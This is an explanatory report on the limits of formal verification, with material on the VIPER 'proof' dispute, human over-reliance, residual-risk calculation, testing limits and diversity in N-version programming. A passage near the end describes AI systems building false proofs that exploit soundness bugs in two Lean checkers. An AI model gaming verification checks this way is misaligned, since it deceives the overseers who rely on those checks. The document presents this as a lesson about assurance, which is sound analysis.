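In 1991, a disagreement about the word "proof" led to a lawsuit. VIPER was a 32-bit microprocessor that three researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British defence laboratory, designed for systems whose failure could kill people. Their leader, John Cullyer, was worried about catastrophes caused by computers. The team planned a chain of proofs to link four descriptions of the chip, each more detailed than the one before:

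1. The top-level specification states what each instruction should do.
2. The major-state machine sets out the stages of carrying out an instruction.
3. The block model describes the main components, such as the arithmetic unit, and how they connect.
4. The gate-level design is detailed enough to control the equipment that makes the chip.

According to MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, the team wrote at the end of 1986 that they had used formal methods to "prove that gate-level realizations conform to this top-level specification". They made clear in the same paper that part of the chain of proof was unfinished, but VIPER was already going on sale. Charter Technologies, a small English company licensed to sell the software tools, advertised VIPER as the first commercially available microprocessor with a proof that the chip conforms to its specification. Hansard (1988), the record of the British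 Parliament, shows that in April 1988 a defence minister expected VIPER to be in critical military equipment from the early 1990s.

Cohn, who did the machine-checked proofs at the University of Cambridge under contract to RSRE, was among the first to object. *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* quotes the advertising and warns that such statements "could have catastrophic results" if people took them to rule out design failure. NASA then commissioned an independent review, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), which examined each link in the chain and concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified".

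| Link | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | Cohn's complete proof, with more than a million steps | The same formula stood for the arithmetic unit on both sides, so the proof did not examine arithmetic |
| Top level to block model | Cohn's partial proof, with more than 7 million steps | Cohn did not complete the final comparison of results |
| Block model to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns | Nobody had proved that the patterns covered every case, and the simulation checked the arithmetic unit only in 4-bit slices |

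The only complete proof did not help connect the specification to the hardware, because nobody had linked the major-state machine to the more detailed levels. The top-level specification also left out some of VIPER's safety features, such as stopping when the memory fails to respond, so even a complete chain of proofs would not have covered them.

Cohn's work revealed mistakes in the major-state machine that invalidated an earlier proof Cullyer had done by hand. The chips did not contain these mistakes, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. This weakened the proofs as evidence about the chips, since there was little reason to assume that the hardware matched the verified description.

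Cohn's findings were slow to reach the people who relied on the claim. *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) cites a *Computer Weekly* article reporting that RSRE received her report in May 1988, while Charter said it did not see it until mid-1989. By July 1990, the Australian company Teknis was threatening to sue for misrepresentation. It had spent 18 months using VIPER to develop a control system for railway signals and crossings, as part of a A$12 million project. The Ministry of Defence called the matter one of "interpretation of the words used to describe the dependability" of the chip. Charter took the ministry to court in January 1991 but went into liquidation before the trial, so the court never ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof.

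The ministry had a reasonable defence of the chip. In May 1991, a minister told Parliament that VIPER had been verified with the best available methods, that its design was more rigorously tested and documented than that of any other microprocessor on the market, and that nobody had found an error in it (Hansard, 1991). MacKenzie confirms that the dispute was never about a fault in the chips. He also gives other reasons for the poor sales, including that VIPER was too simple and slow for many uses. When the minister answered, no safety-critical system under the ministry's control used VIPER.

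Advertising for VIPER promised a proof from the specification down to the chip, but no such proof existed. Buyers who relied on that claim trusted the verification too much, however good the chip turned out to be. John Kershaw, VIPER's project leader, conceded in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report that strict mathematics does not justify claiming a "proof" of any physical device. The libcrux dispute, more than thirty years later, was also about how much of a product the word "verified" covered.

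### Whether people can check a specification

VIPER's buyers could not easily have examined the proofs, but they might have hoped to judge the specification. Researchers often argue that people can read formal specifications, unlike the weights of a neural network. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, the notation used in formulas such as □(CTE ≤ 1.5). None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

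Siu and colleagues tested it on 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups. The task was based on capture the flag, in which the blue team's robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red ones. Each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. Each case showed the starting position and a specification that the blue team's plan had to satisfy. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some of those plans would let blue lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Beforehand, they received instructions and practice questions with feedback.

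On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they usually also accepted specifications that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer who did the same with a taxiing specification would miss the signed-offset error, which is noticeable only when picturing an aircraft far off on the negative side.

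Presenting the specification in English instead of symbols made no measurable difference, although participants preferred English. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (its correlation with score was 0.28). But the 13 participants who knew the field well were highly confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

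These figures do not give an error rate for professional reviewers. The game was new to everyone, and participants earned 67 cents for a correct answer but lost nothing for a wrong one. Engineers who review a real specification know the system and have more time. But the specifications in the study had at most 49 symbols, far fewer than most real robots would need.

### Explanations and people's own checks

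Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who understand a system well are better at noticing its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats. One group had no model, and the others had help from a simple one. Everyone saw the same flats, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two features of a flat or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden.

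In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated prices for ten ordinary flats and then for two odd ones. The odder of the two had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high.

People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow it more closely on the ordinary flats, where everyone would have done better on average by accepting its predictions. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the wrong prediction than people who could not. Participants therefore relied too little on the model when its predictions were good and too much when they were bad, and seeing how it worked made the over-reliance worse. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the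 same results.

The first experiment also gives a reason not to measure reliance by questionnaire. People reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally closely. In the second experiment, even the difference in reported confidence was not significant.

Explanations did little to protect professionals either. In a 2023 *JAMA* study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American hospital clinicians used written cases to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when images highlighted the areas of the X-ray that influenced the model. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without these explanations and by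 9.1 points with them. The explanations often highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have exposed the bias, but the 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Some kinds of information have helped people judge when to rely on a system. In a 2025 study of 308 people by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contained contradictions. In 2024, Cresswell and colleagues tested a stated guarantee by giving people sets of possible answers that would include the right one with a known frequency. People did better when the size of the sets varied with the difficulty of the question than when all the sets were the same size, even though the guaranteed frequency was the same. The improvement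 therefore came from showing which cases were uncertain, not from the guarantee alone.

These experiments concern explanations and predictions, and few studies test whether the word "verified" itself makes people less careful. The closest evidence from industry is an opinion survey of 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, reported in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023). Most thought that formal verification could make a system safer, although the engineers found formal notation and inconsistent specifications hard to understand. They may well be right about safety, and the survey did not examine whether this belief led anyone to test less. But engineers who value a proof they find hard to read have to rely on someone else to explain what it covers.

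### When organisations drop other safeguards

An organisation can over-rely on evidence that few of its members have examined. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that leaking fuel had most probably reached a hot air duct. The danger had existed for decades, and the aircraft's recent safety case should have identified it.

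Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because the type had flown for some thirty years, so the work became mostly paperwork. When BAE Systems, the contractor, handed the case over, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but the customer got the impression that the task was complete. The Nimrod case is evidence about safety paperwork in general, since it did not rest on formal proof. But an organisation could misuse a proof in the same way if it cared more about getting a certificate than about finding out whether its system was safe.

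In a 2017 paper in *Safety Science*, Rae and Alexander call this kind of problem "probative blindness". A safety activity has probative value if its result could change what people believe about the system's safety. An activity without that value can still make people feel more confident. Before the work begins, a manager could check for this by asking which result would delay the project. If no result would, the work cannot justify removing another safeguard.

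Dropping a safeguard because of a proof can also be reasonable. Aviation has explicit rules for it in DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software. Under DO-333, a developer can use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests, on several conditions:

- The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning.
- The developer must justify that the method is sound.
- The developer must state and justify every assumption behind the analysis.
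- If the proof is about the source code, the developer must show that the property still holds for the compiled program.

Some tests on the actual aircraft computer remain compulsory, because a proof about a program cannot show that the hardware runs it properly.

The taxiing proof would have trouble meeting DO-333's condition on assumptions, because the evidence for its image generator comes only from a simulator. DO-333 makes the developer justify each replacement of testing with proof separately, so a proof of one property does not become a reason to stop testing another. It would not prevent every case of over-reliance, since a reviewer can still accept a weak justification.

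### What might reduce over-reliance

The simplest remedy is to state the scope next to the claim. During the VIPER dispute, Cohn proposed that anyone who calls a device "verified" should say how detailed the verified descriptions were, which features they left out, and which assumptions the proof made about starting conditions and normal operation. She noticed that these assumptions always appear in the theorem itself but are easily left out of informal summaries and advertisements.

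Goguen (2006), in *Theorem Proving and Algebra*, suggested that knowingly making misleading claims about the reliability of a critical system should perhaps be a crime. In his view, the most anyone can truthfully say of a "verified chip" is that certain kinds of design error are far less likely.

If the developers of the taxiing aircraft followed Cohn's rules, they might replace the label "formally verified" with this description: "In a computer model based on simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centreline from most starting positions at 5 metres per second. The proof does not cover shadows, other weather or the 1.5-metre limit." A ground controller could read this in a few seconds, while understanding the theorem might take days.

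Such a statement would probably help, but the evidence is indirect. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told some participants when a flat had an unusual combination of rooms. Among these participants, the extra over-reliance that came with seeing the formula essentially disappeared. This suggests people can use a warning about the case in front of them. A general list of assumptions is harder to use, because readers have to notice for themselves that one has failed.

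Another possible remedy is for people to form their own opinion first. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew they would see a model. Those who could then see its formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people may have noticed the odd flats because they had first looked at them without the formula to distract them. But the experiments used different procedures, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the result with the warnings.

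The evidence on training is mixed. In Rick Vinter's earlier studies of computer scientists who used the specification language Z, which Siu and colleagues cite, short courses helped people to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly, and years of experience best predicted accuracy. Siu and colleagues suggest three ideas, which they have not tested: teaching people to look for ways to break a specification, as auditors do; showing them examples of behaviour that it permits; and asking them which of several specifications is valid instead of whether a particular one is.

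Better explanations of failed proofs may help engineers who already use verification tools. Kaleeswaran and colleagues showed 13 Bosch engineers a tool's raw output and then a version that highlighted the inconsistent requirements and the faulty components. Most said the second version gave them a better and quicker understanding. The study had no comparison group, and everyone saw the raw output first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The explanations also apply only when verification fails. When it succeeds, engineers still have to work out what the proof left out.

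Researchers could test directly, without much difficulty, whether the word "verified" makes people less careful and whether stating the proof's scope prevents this. They could show three groups the same recordings of the taxiing aircraft, including some in which it starts to drift. They could tell one group nothing about verification, another that the system was "formally verified", and the third exactly what the proof covered. They could then compare how many drifts each group missed and how often it intervened unnecessarily.

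## Estimating the risk that remains

Telling a ground controller what a proof leaves out does not tell them how much risk the omissions carry. To estimate that, engineers have to judge how likely an assumption is to be false and what happens if it is. The formula is short:

P(failure) = P(failure | assumptions hold) × P(assumptions hold) + P(failure | an assumption is false) × P(an assumption is false),

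where the vertical bar means "given that". A proof can limit only the first of these four quantities.

### When the proof may not apply

Suppose a proof limits a system's failure rate to 10^−9 per hour as long as its assumptions hold. If there is a one in a thousand chance that an assumption is false, and the system would then fail at a rate of 10^−2 per hour, this possibility adds 10^−3 × 10^−2 = 10^−5 per hour to the expected failure rate, which is ten thousand times the limit in the proof.

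| Proven rate (per hour) | Chance that an assumption is false | Failure rate if it is (per hour) | Total (per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 | 10^−3 | 10^−2 | 1.0001 × 10^−5 |
| 10^−12 | 10^−3 | 10^−2 | 1.0000 × 10^−5 |
| 10^−9 | 10^−4 | 10^−2 | 1.0 × 10^−6 |
| 10^−9 | 10^−3 | 10^−4 | 1.0 × 10^−7 |

As with model mismatch, a stronger proof hardly changes the total risk. Checking the assumptions more thoroughly, or making the system fail less often when they are false, reduces that risk almost proportionally.

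*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the formula to scientific reports about possible catastrophes. When a report puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall probability is just over one in a million. The correction matters mainly for very small probabilities, since a reported risk of 10% might change only to 10.001%.

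An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Ord and colleagues cite the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test as an example of a bad model. The bomb's designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

They also looked for evidence of how often arguments are flawed. One analysis of biomedical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with serious errors is probably higher. For verified software, 0.1% may be too low. Fonseca and colleagues examined only three systems with machine-checked proofs and found bugs in all three.

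The failure rate when an assumption is false is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that we learn nothing about a system's true failure rate by discovering that a proof is wrong. The rate could be very high or very low. As a cautious default, they suggest assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption does. For the taxiing aircraft, simulations provide a better basis for an estimate. In Fremont and colleagues' simulations, which no proof covered, the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. If a verified network did equally badly whenever its assumptions failed, and they failed in 1% of runs, the aircraft would leave the runway about once in 1,100 runs, however strong the proof.

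Ord and colleagues argue that doubts about an argument tend to raise the risk estimate when the argument gives a probability of one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher. They agree that, in general, such doubts could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. They also apply the point to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take reports at face value, the estimate in their example would rise from 10^−9 to about 10^−7.

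A total failure rate of 10^−5 per hour can describe two different situations. In the first, a shadow makes an assumption false for one hour in every thousand, so the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 hours is about 1%. In the second, there is one chance in a thousand that the model has the wrong steering geometry, which would make the assumption false all the time. The chance of any failure over 1,000 hours is then about 0.1%, but if the geometry is wrong, we would expect about ten failures. Testing should reveal a permanent flaw of that kind.

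### How much testing it takes

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Engineers who see 3/p trials without a failure can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p. For p = 10^−4, 3/p is the 30,000 observations mentioned earlier.

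For a failure rate of 10^−9 per hour, the same rule gives 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Such a strict target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a critical system that met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to shorten the testing time. Their target was ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10^−9 in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would still take 114 years. Running tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. A controller that acts once a second, as the taxiing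 controller does, would need about 114,000 years at a tenth of a second per test. A large enough data centre could now divide the work among many thousands of processors, but the tests would then use simulated images, and somebody would have to show that the simulator was accurate enough.

Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the ratio of total test time to the expected time until the next failure was 22 after 40 failures and 70 after 130. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can be confident in the repaired version.

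These figures are valid only if the tests resemble actual use. Even 30,000 taxiing runs on clear mornings would be poor evidence about taxiing in rain, and an airline could not detect this problem from the 3/p rule.

### Adding test results to a proof

Since testing alone cannot support the strictest claims, Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who makes them must start with strong, well-founded beliefs about the system. Verification can supply some of the reasons for those beliefs. One way to express its contribution is the probability of perfection, the probability that a system will never fail in its stated use. This refers to the real system, so the estimate must allow for false assumptions as well as bugs.

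Suppose that after reviewing a proof, engineers are 90% sure that an aircraft's taxiing system is perfect, but have no idea how often it would fail if it isn't perfect. The aircraft then completes 10,000 runs without a failure, and the engineers want to know the chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000.

Conservative Bayesian inference answers this by assuming the worst about whatever the engineers do not know. Let x be the failure probability per run of an imperfect system, and let u = (1 − x)^10,000 be its chance of getting through 10,000 runs. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 runs is

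0.1 × u(1 − u) / (0.9 + 0.1u).

The engineers don't know u, so they use the value that makes the answer largest, about 0.49. This corresponds to a flaw that causes a failure about once in 14,000 runs. A more frequent flaw would probably have shown up already, and a rarer one would probably stay hidden in the next 10,000 runs too.

| Evidence | Chance of a failure in the next 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
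| 90% belief in perfection, no testing | at most 10% |
| 10,000 runs without failure, no prior belief | about 50% |
| Both | at most 2.6% |

The middle figure comes from Littlewood and Strigini, who show that someone with no prior knowledge should give a system a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The figure depends on how they represent ignorance, whereas the other two are worst cases. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation for collections of prior beliefs, since engineers can rarely justify a single one.

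The same method can be applied to the system with a proven rate of 10^−9 per hour and one chance in a thousand of a permanently false assumption. After t hours without a failure, the assumption adds at most about 3.7 × 10^−4 / t to the expected failure rate. After 1,000 hours this is 3.7 × 10^−7 per hour. To bring it down to 10^−9 would take about 370,000 hours, which 100 aircraft could accumulate in five months of continuous running. With one chance in ten of a false assumption, it would take about 39 million hours. (These are limits on an expected rate, so they are only roughly comparable with the 3 billion hours for 95% confidence.)

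So the combination can be powerful, but the result depends heavily on the prior belief, which is difficult to justify. One basis for that belief is the record of earlier projects. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that it will succeed again as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify a belief of 90%. A belief of 99.9% would require 998 successes out of 998, all on similar systems. They add that nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are, and that few methods come with reliable records of success.

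The tests may also be less independent than they look. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to runs whose outcomes may depend on one another. If the evidence is weak enough, an assessor who keeps assuming the worst becomes less confident as successes accumulate, because a very long run of successes is also likely if each test largely repeats the one before. Ten thousand taxiing runs in the same light, for example, might provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent ones.

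### Waymo's average and the freeway closures

The robotaxi company Waymo has driven enough on real roads to show how informative an average can be, and what it can conceal. By Waymo's count, its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That is an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025.

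Independent researchers have found something similar with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The second figure varied from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin figure rests on about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had only two or three such crashes over that distance at the study's average rate, so the Austin figure means very little.

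Yet on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident, a car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo stresses that there were no injuries or collisions. It then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

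These facts are consistent with the 82%. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers leaves out freeways, and the institute's study excluded them too. Including them might barely have changed the average. In data up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.91 for the human benchmark. If one mile in a thousand ran through a construction closure, and the cars crashed there 100 times as often as elsewhere, their average would rise to 0.78, still 80% below the benchmark. In the closures, the rate would be 71 per million miles, about 18 times the human average.

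The closures also show why a repair needs its own evidence. Similar incidents in May had led Waymo to pause freeway rides and make corrections. It gradually resumed the rides from late July, but according to the regulator, the cars kept entering construction zones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from the accumulated miles. The record is strong evidence that the cars have been safer than human drivers on city streets. In judging how they handle freeway closures, though, the regulator reasonably gave more weight to a few dangerous incidents without a crash than to millions of uneventful miles on other roads.

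### Whether the numbers are invented

Many safety engineers distrust calculations like the ones above because the most important inputs are opinions. For example, nobody has counted how often the assumptions behind taxiing proofs turn out to be false. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway also reviewed methods for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves, and showed in a 2017 paper in *Safety Science* that the methods could give implausible results. Proponents had mostly supported the methods with worked examples whose answers looked sensible, instead of with experiments or historical data.

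The criticism applies fully to any method that uses an unvalidated formula to turn a reviewer's impressions into a single confidence score. The total-probability formula is different because it follows from the axioms of probability. Its inputs can still be wrong, though, and a figure such as 10^−5 can make a guess look like a measurement.

But people who leave the numbers out are still guessing. A manager who approves the taxiing aircraft because of a proof has in effect decided that the chance of a false assumption, multiplied by the chance of failure if it is false, is small enough. Others can challenge that judgment only if it is written down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, makes the same argument. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. People have to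 work with experts' rough and disputed probabilities when they must make a decision and doing nothing is one of the options.

We can also use the formula without inventing an answer, by starting from an acceptable total risk and working backwards. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths, and that only one in 10,000 safety arguments of that quality contains a serious error. The chance of disaster if the argument was wrong would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

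If a system fails at a rate of 10^−2 per hour when an assumption is false, a total failure rate of 10^−9 per hour is possible only if the chance that the assumption is false is below one in ten million. Engineers can see without a precise estimate that they could never show this. The backward calculation is therefore most useful for rejecting claims that are too strong. Its inputs are uncertain, so it is much less useful for choosing between two systems whose estimates differ by a factor of three.

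### How three standards deal with it

Engineering standards differ in how much they require risk to be quantified. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets numerical targets. At its highest level, a system that operates continuously must have fewer than 10^−8 dangerous failures per hour. Engineers use the failure rates of the hardware's parts to calculate whether it meets the target. Software does not wear out, so the 2010 edition instead prescribes methods for developing and checking it, which become more demanding at higher levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing when engineers validate software for the top level, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating a rate of 10^−8 per hour would take 300 million hours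 of testing without a failure.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken, for example because the camera software does not recognise a construction barrier. Developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. They have to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones until they can argue that few enough remain. To judge this, they set an acceptance criterion, such as being safer than a human driver, and derive a testing target from it. This method comes closest to addressing dangers that nobody has recognised, but the result still depends on test drives that resemble real traffic.

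ISO 14971 requires makers of medical devices to judge each residual risk separately and then all of them together, weighed against the device's benefits. The 2019 edition does not require numerical estimates. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of a harm, it must list the possible consequences and base its evaluation on those. It must also keep collecting information after the device is on sale and reconsider its judgement if a previously unrecognised hazard appears.

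None of the three makes developers estimate the probability that their safety argument is mistaken. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the British government's defence laboratory, says standards are unlikely to require developers of software to quantify its reliability, because doing so is not always practical. He warns that developers who merely follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk when quantification is practical.

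British nuclear industry guidance from the early 1990s, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, barred anyone from claiming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure can support a claim at that limit. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate safety system.

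## Combining assurance methods in a safety case

Nuclear plants add a separate safety system when one is not enough, and safety cases often apply the same reasoning to evidence. They combine a proof with tests, explanations and runtime monitoring, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Every assurance method misses some faults.
2. Different methods miss different faults.
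3. Together, they therefore leave less risk than any one of them alone.
4. The gain is worth the cost.

The premise that every method misses something is better supported than the others. Few people would dispute it, because proofs have missed wrong specifications, tests have missed rare conditions, and interpretability tools have missed planted behaviours.

### The arithmetic of two legs

A second protection, such as an automatic brake, can prevent an accident, whereas a second argument leg can only affect whether people accept the system. But either is less useful if whatever defeats the first protection or argument leg also defeats the second.

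Suppose a taxiing system is unsafe, and each of two argument legs has a probability p = 0.05 of wrongly supporting the claim that it is safe. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability 0.05², or 0.0025. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation | Both legs wrong | Second leg wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|
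| 0 | 0.0025 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.017 | 33.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.031 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.3, a joint error is almost seven times as likely as it would be if the legs' errors were independent. The second leg still cuts the chance of wrongly accepting the system by two thirds, while halving the error rate of the first leg would cut it only by half, from 0.05 to 0.025. Adding the second leg is the better option as long as the correlation is below about 0.47.

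Failures are often correlated because a single fault or false assumption defeats several protections or argument legs at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Nobody can determine the correlation by reading a safety case, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and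 Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another, heavily tested program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

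About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for these mistakes, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities. They concluded that the programs' errors were not independent for this problem, though N-version programming may still be useful.

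*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five agent systems, running 23 models, wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Using different languages or agents did not remove the overlap. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which is sometimes smaller.

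Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this gain came from one bad program, which two correct partners would always outvote. It failed 10,469 times, more than half the total for all 48 programs.

Almost all the failures that remained after voting came from a single shared fault. The published counts imply that 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Voting could not correct these failures when at least two of the three programs had the fault, which is the case for 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three. The shared fault alone would therefore cause an average of 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 130.96 failures per group, and the reported average was 130.99. Voting removed nearly all the failures caused by individual mistakes.

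These experiments support a weaker version of the second premise. Separately developed programs contain different faults, but they also share some, especially where the problem is hard. Argument legs that use different methods may share fewer faults than programs written from one specification, but nobody has measured this in a comparable experiment.

### Separate checkers and deliberate attacks

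The 2026 Lean case, in which one false proof passed two separately written checkers with different bugs, shows another limit of combining methods. An AI system searching for a way past both checkers can deliberately build a proof that exploits both bugs, so error rates measured on random proofs can understate the risk. If each checker wrongly accepted one random false proof in a million, and their errors were independent, a random false proof would pass both about once in a trillion times. That estimate doesn't apply to a proof built to exploit the bugs. According to Brossard, Lean's creator commented that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

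A second checker still helps, but the one-in-a-trillion figure doesn't measure how often a determined search will succeed. Running the same checker twice helps less. When Brossard rechecked a false proof with Lean's replay tool, which relies on Lean's own kernel, the tool also accepted it.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that two systems fail independently. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and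 much simpler, and might have no design faults.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, so a system failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
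3. B is either perfect or imperfect for good, whatever the present demand. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A on this demand therefore gives no information about whether B is perfect.

It follows that

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Multiplying failure probabilities does not work for two ordinary channels, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel independently fails on 10% of those and on no others. Each channel then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of 1 in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. B is either perfect or imperfect, whatever the demand, so this problem does not arise for it.

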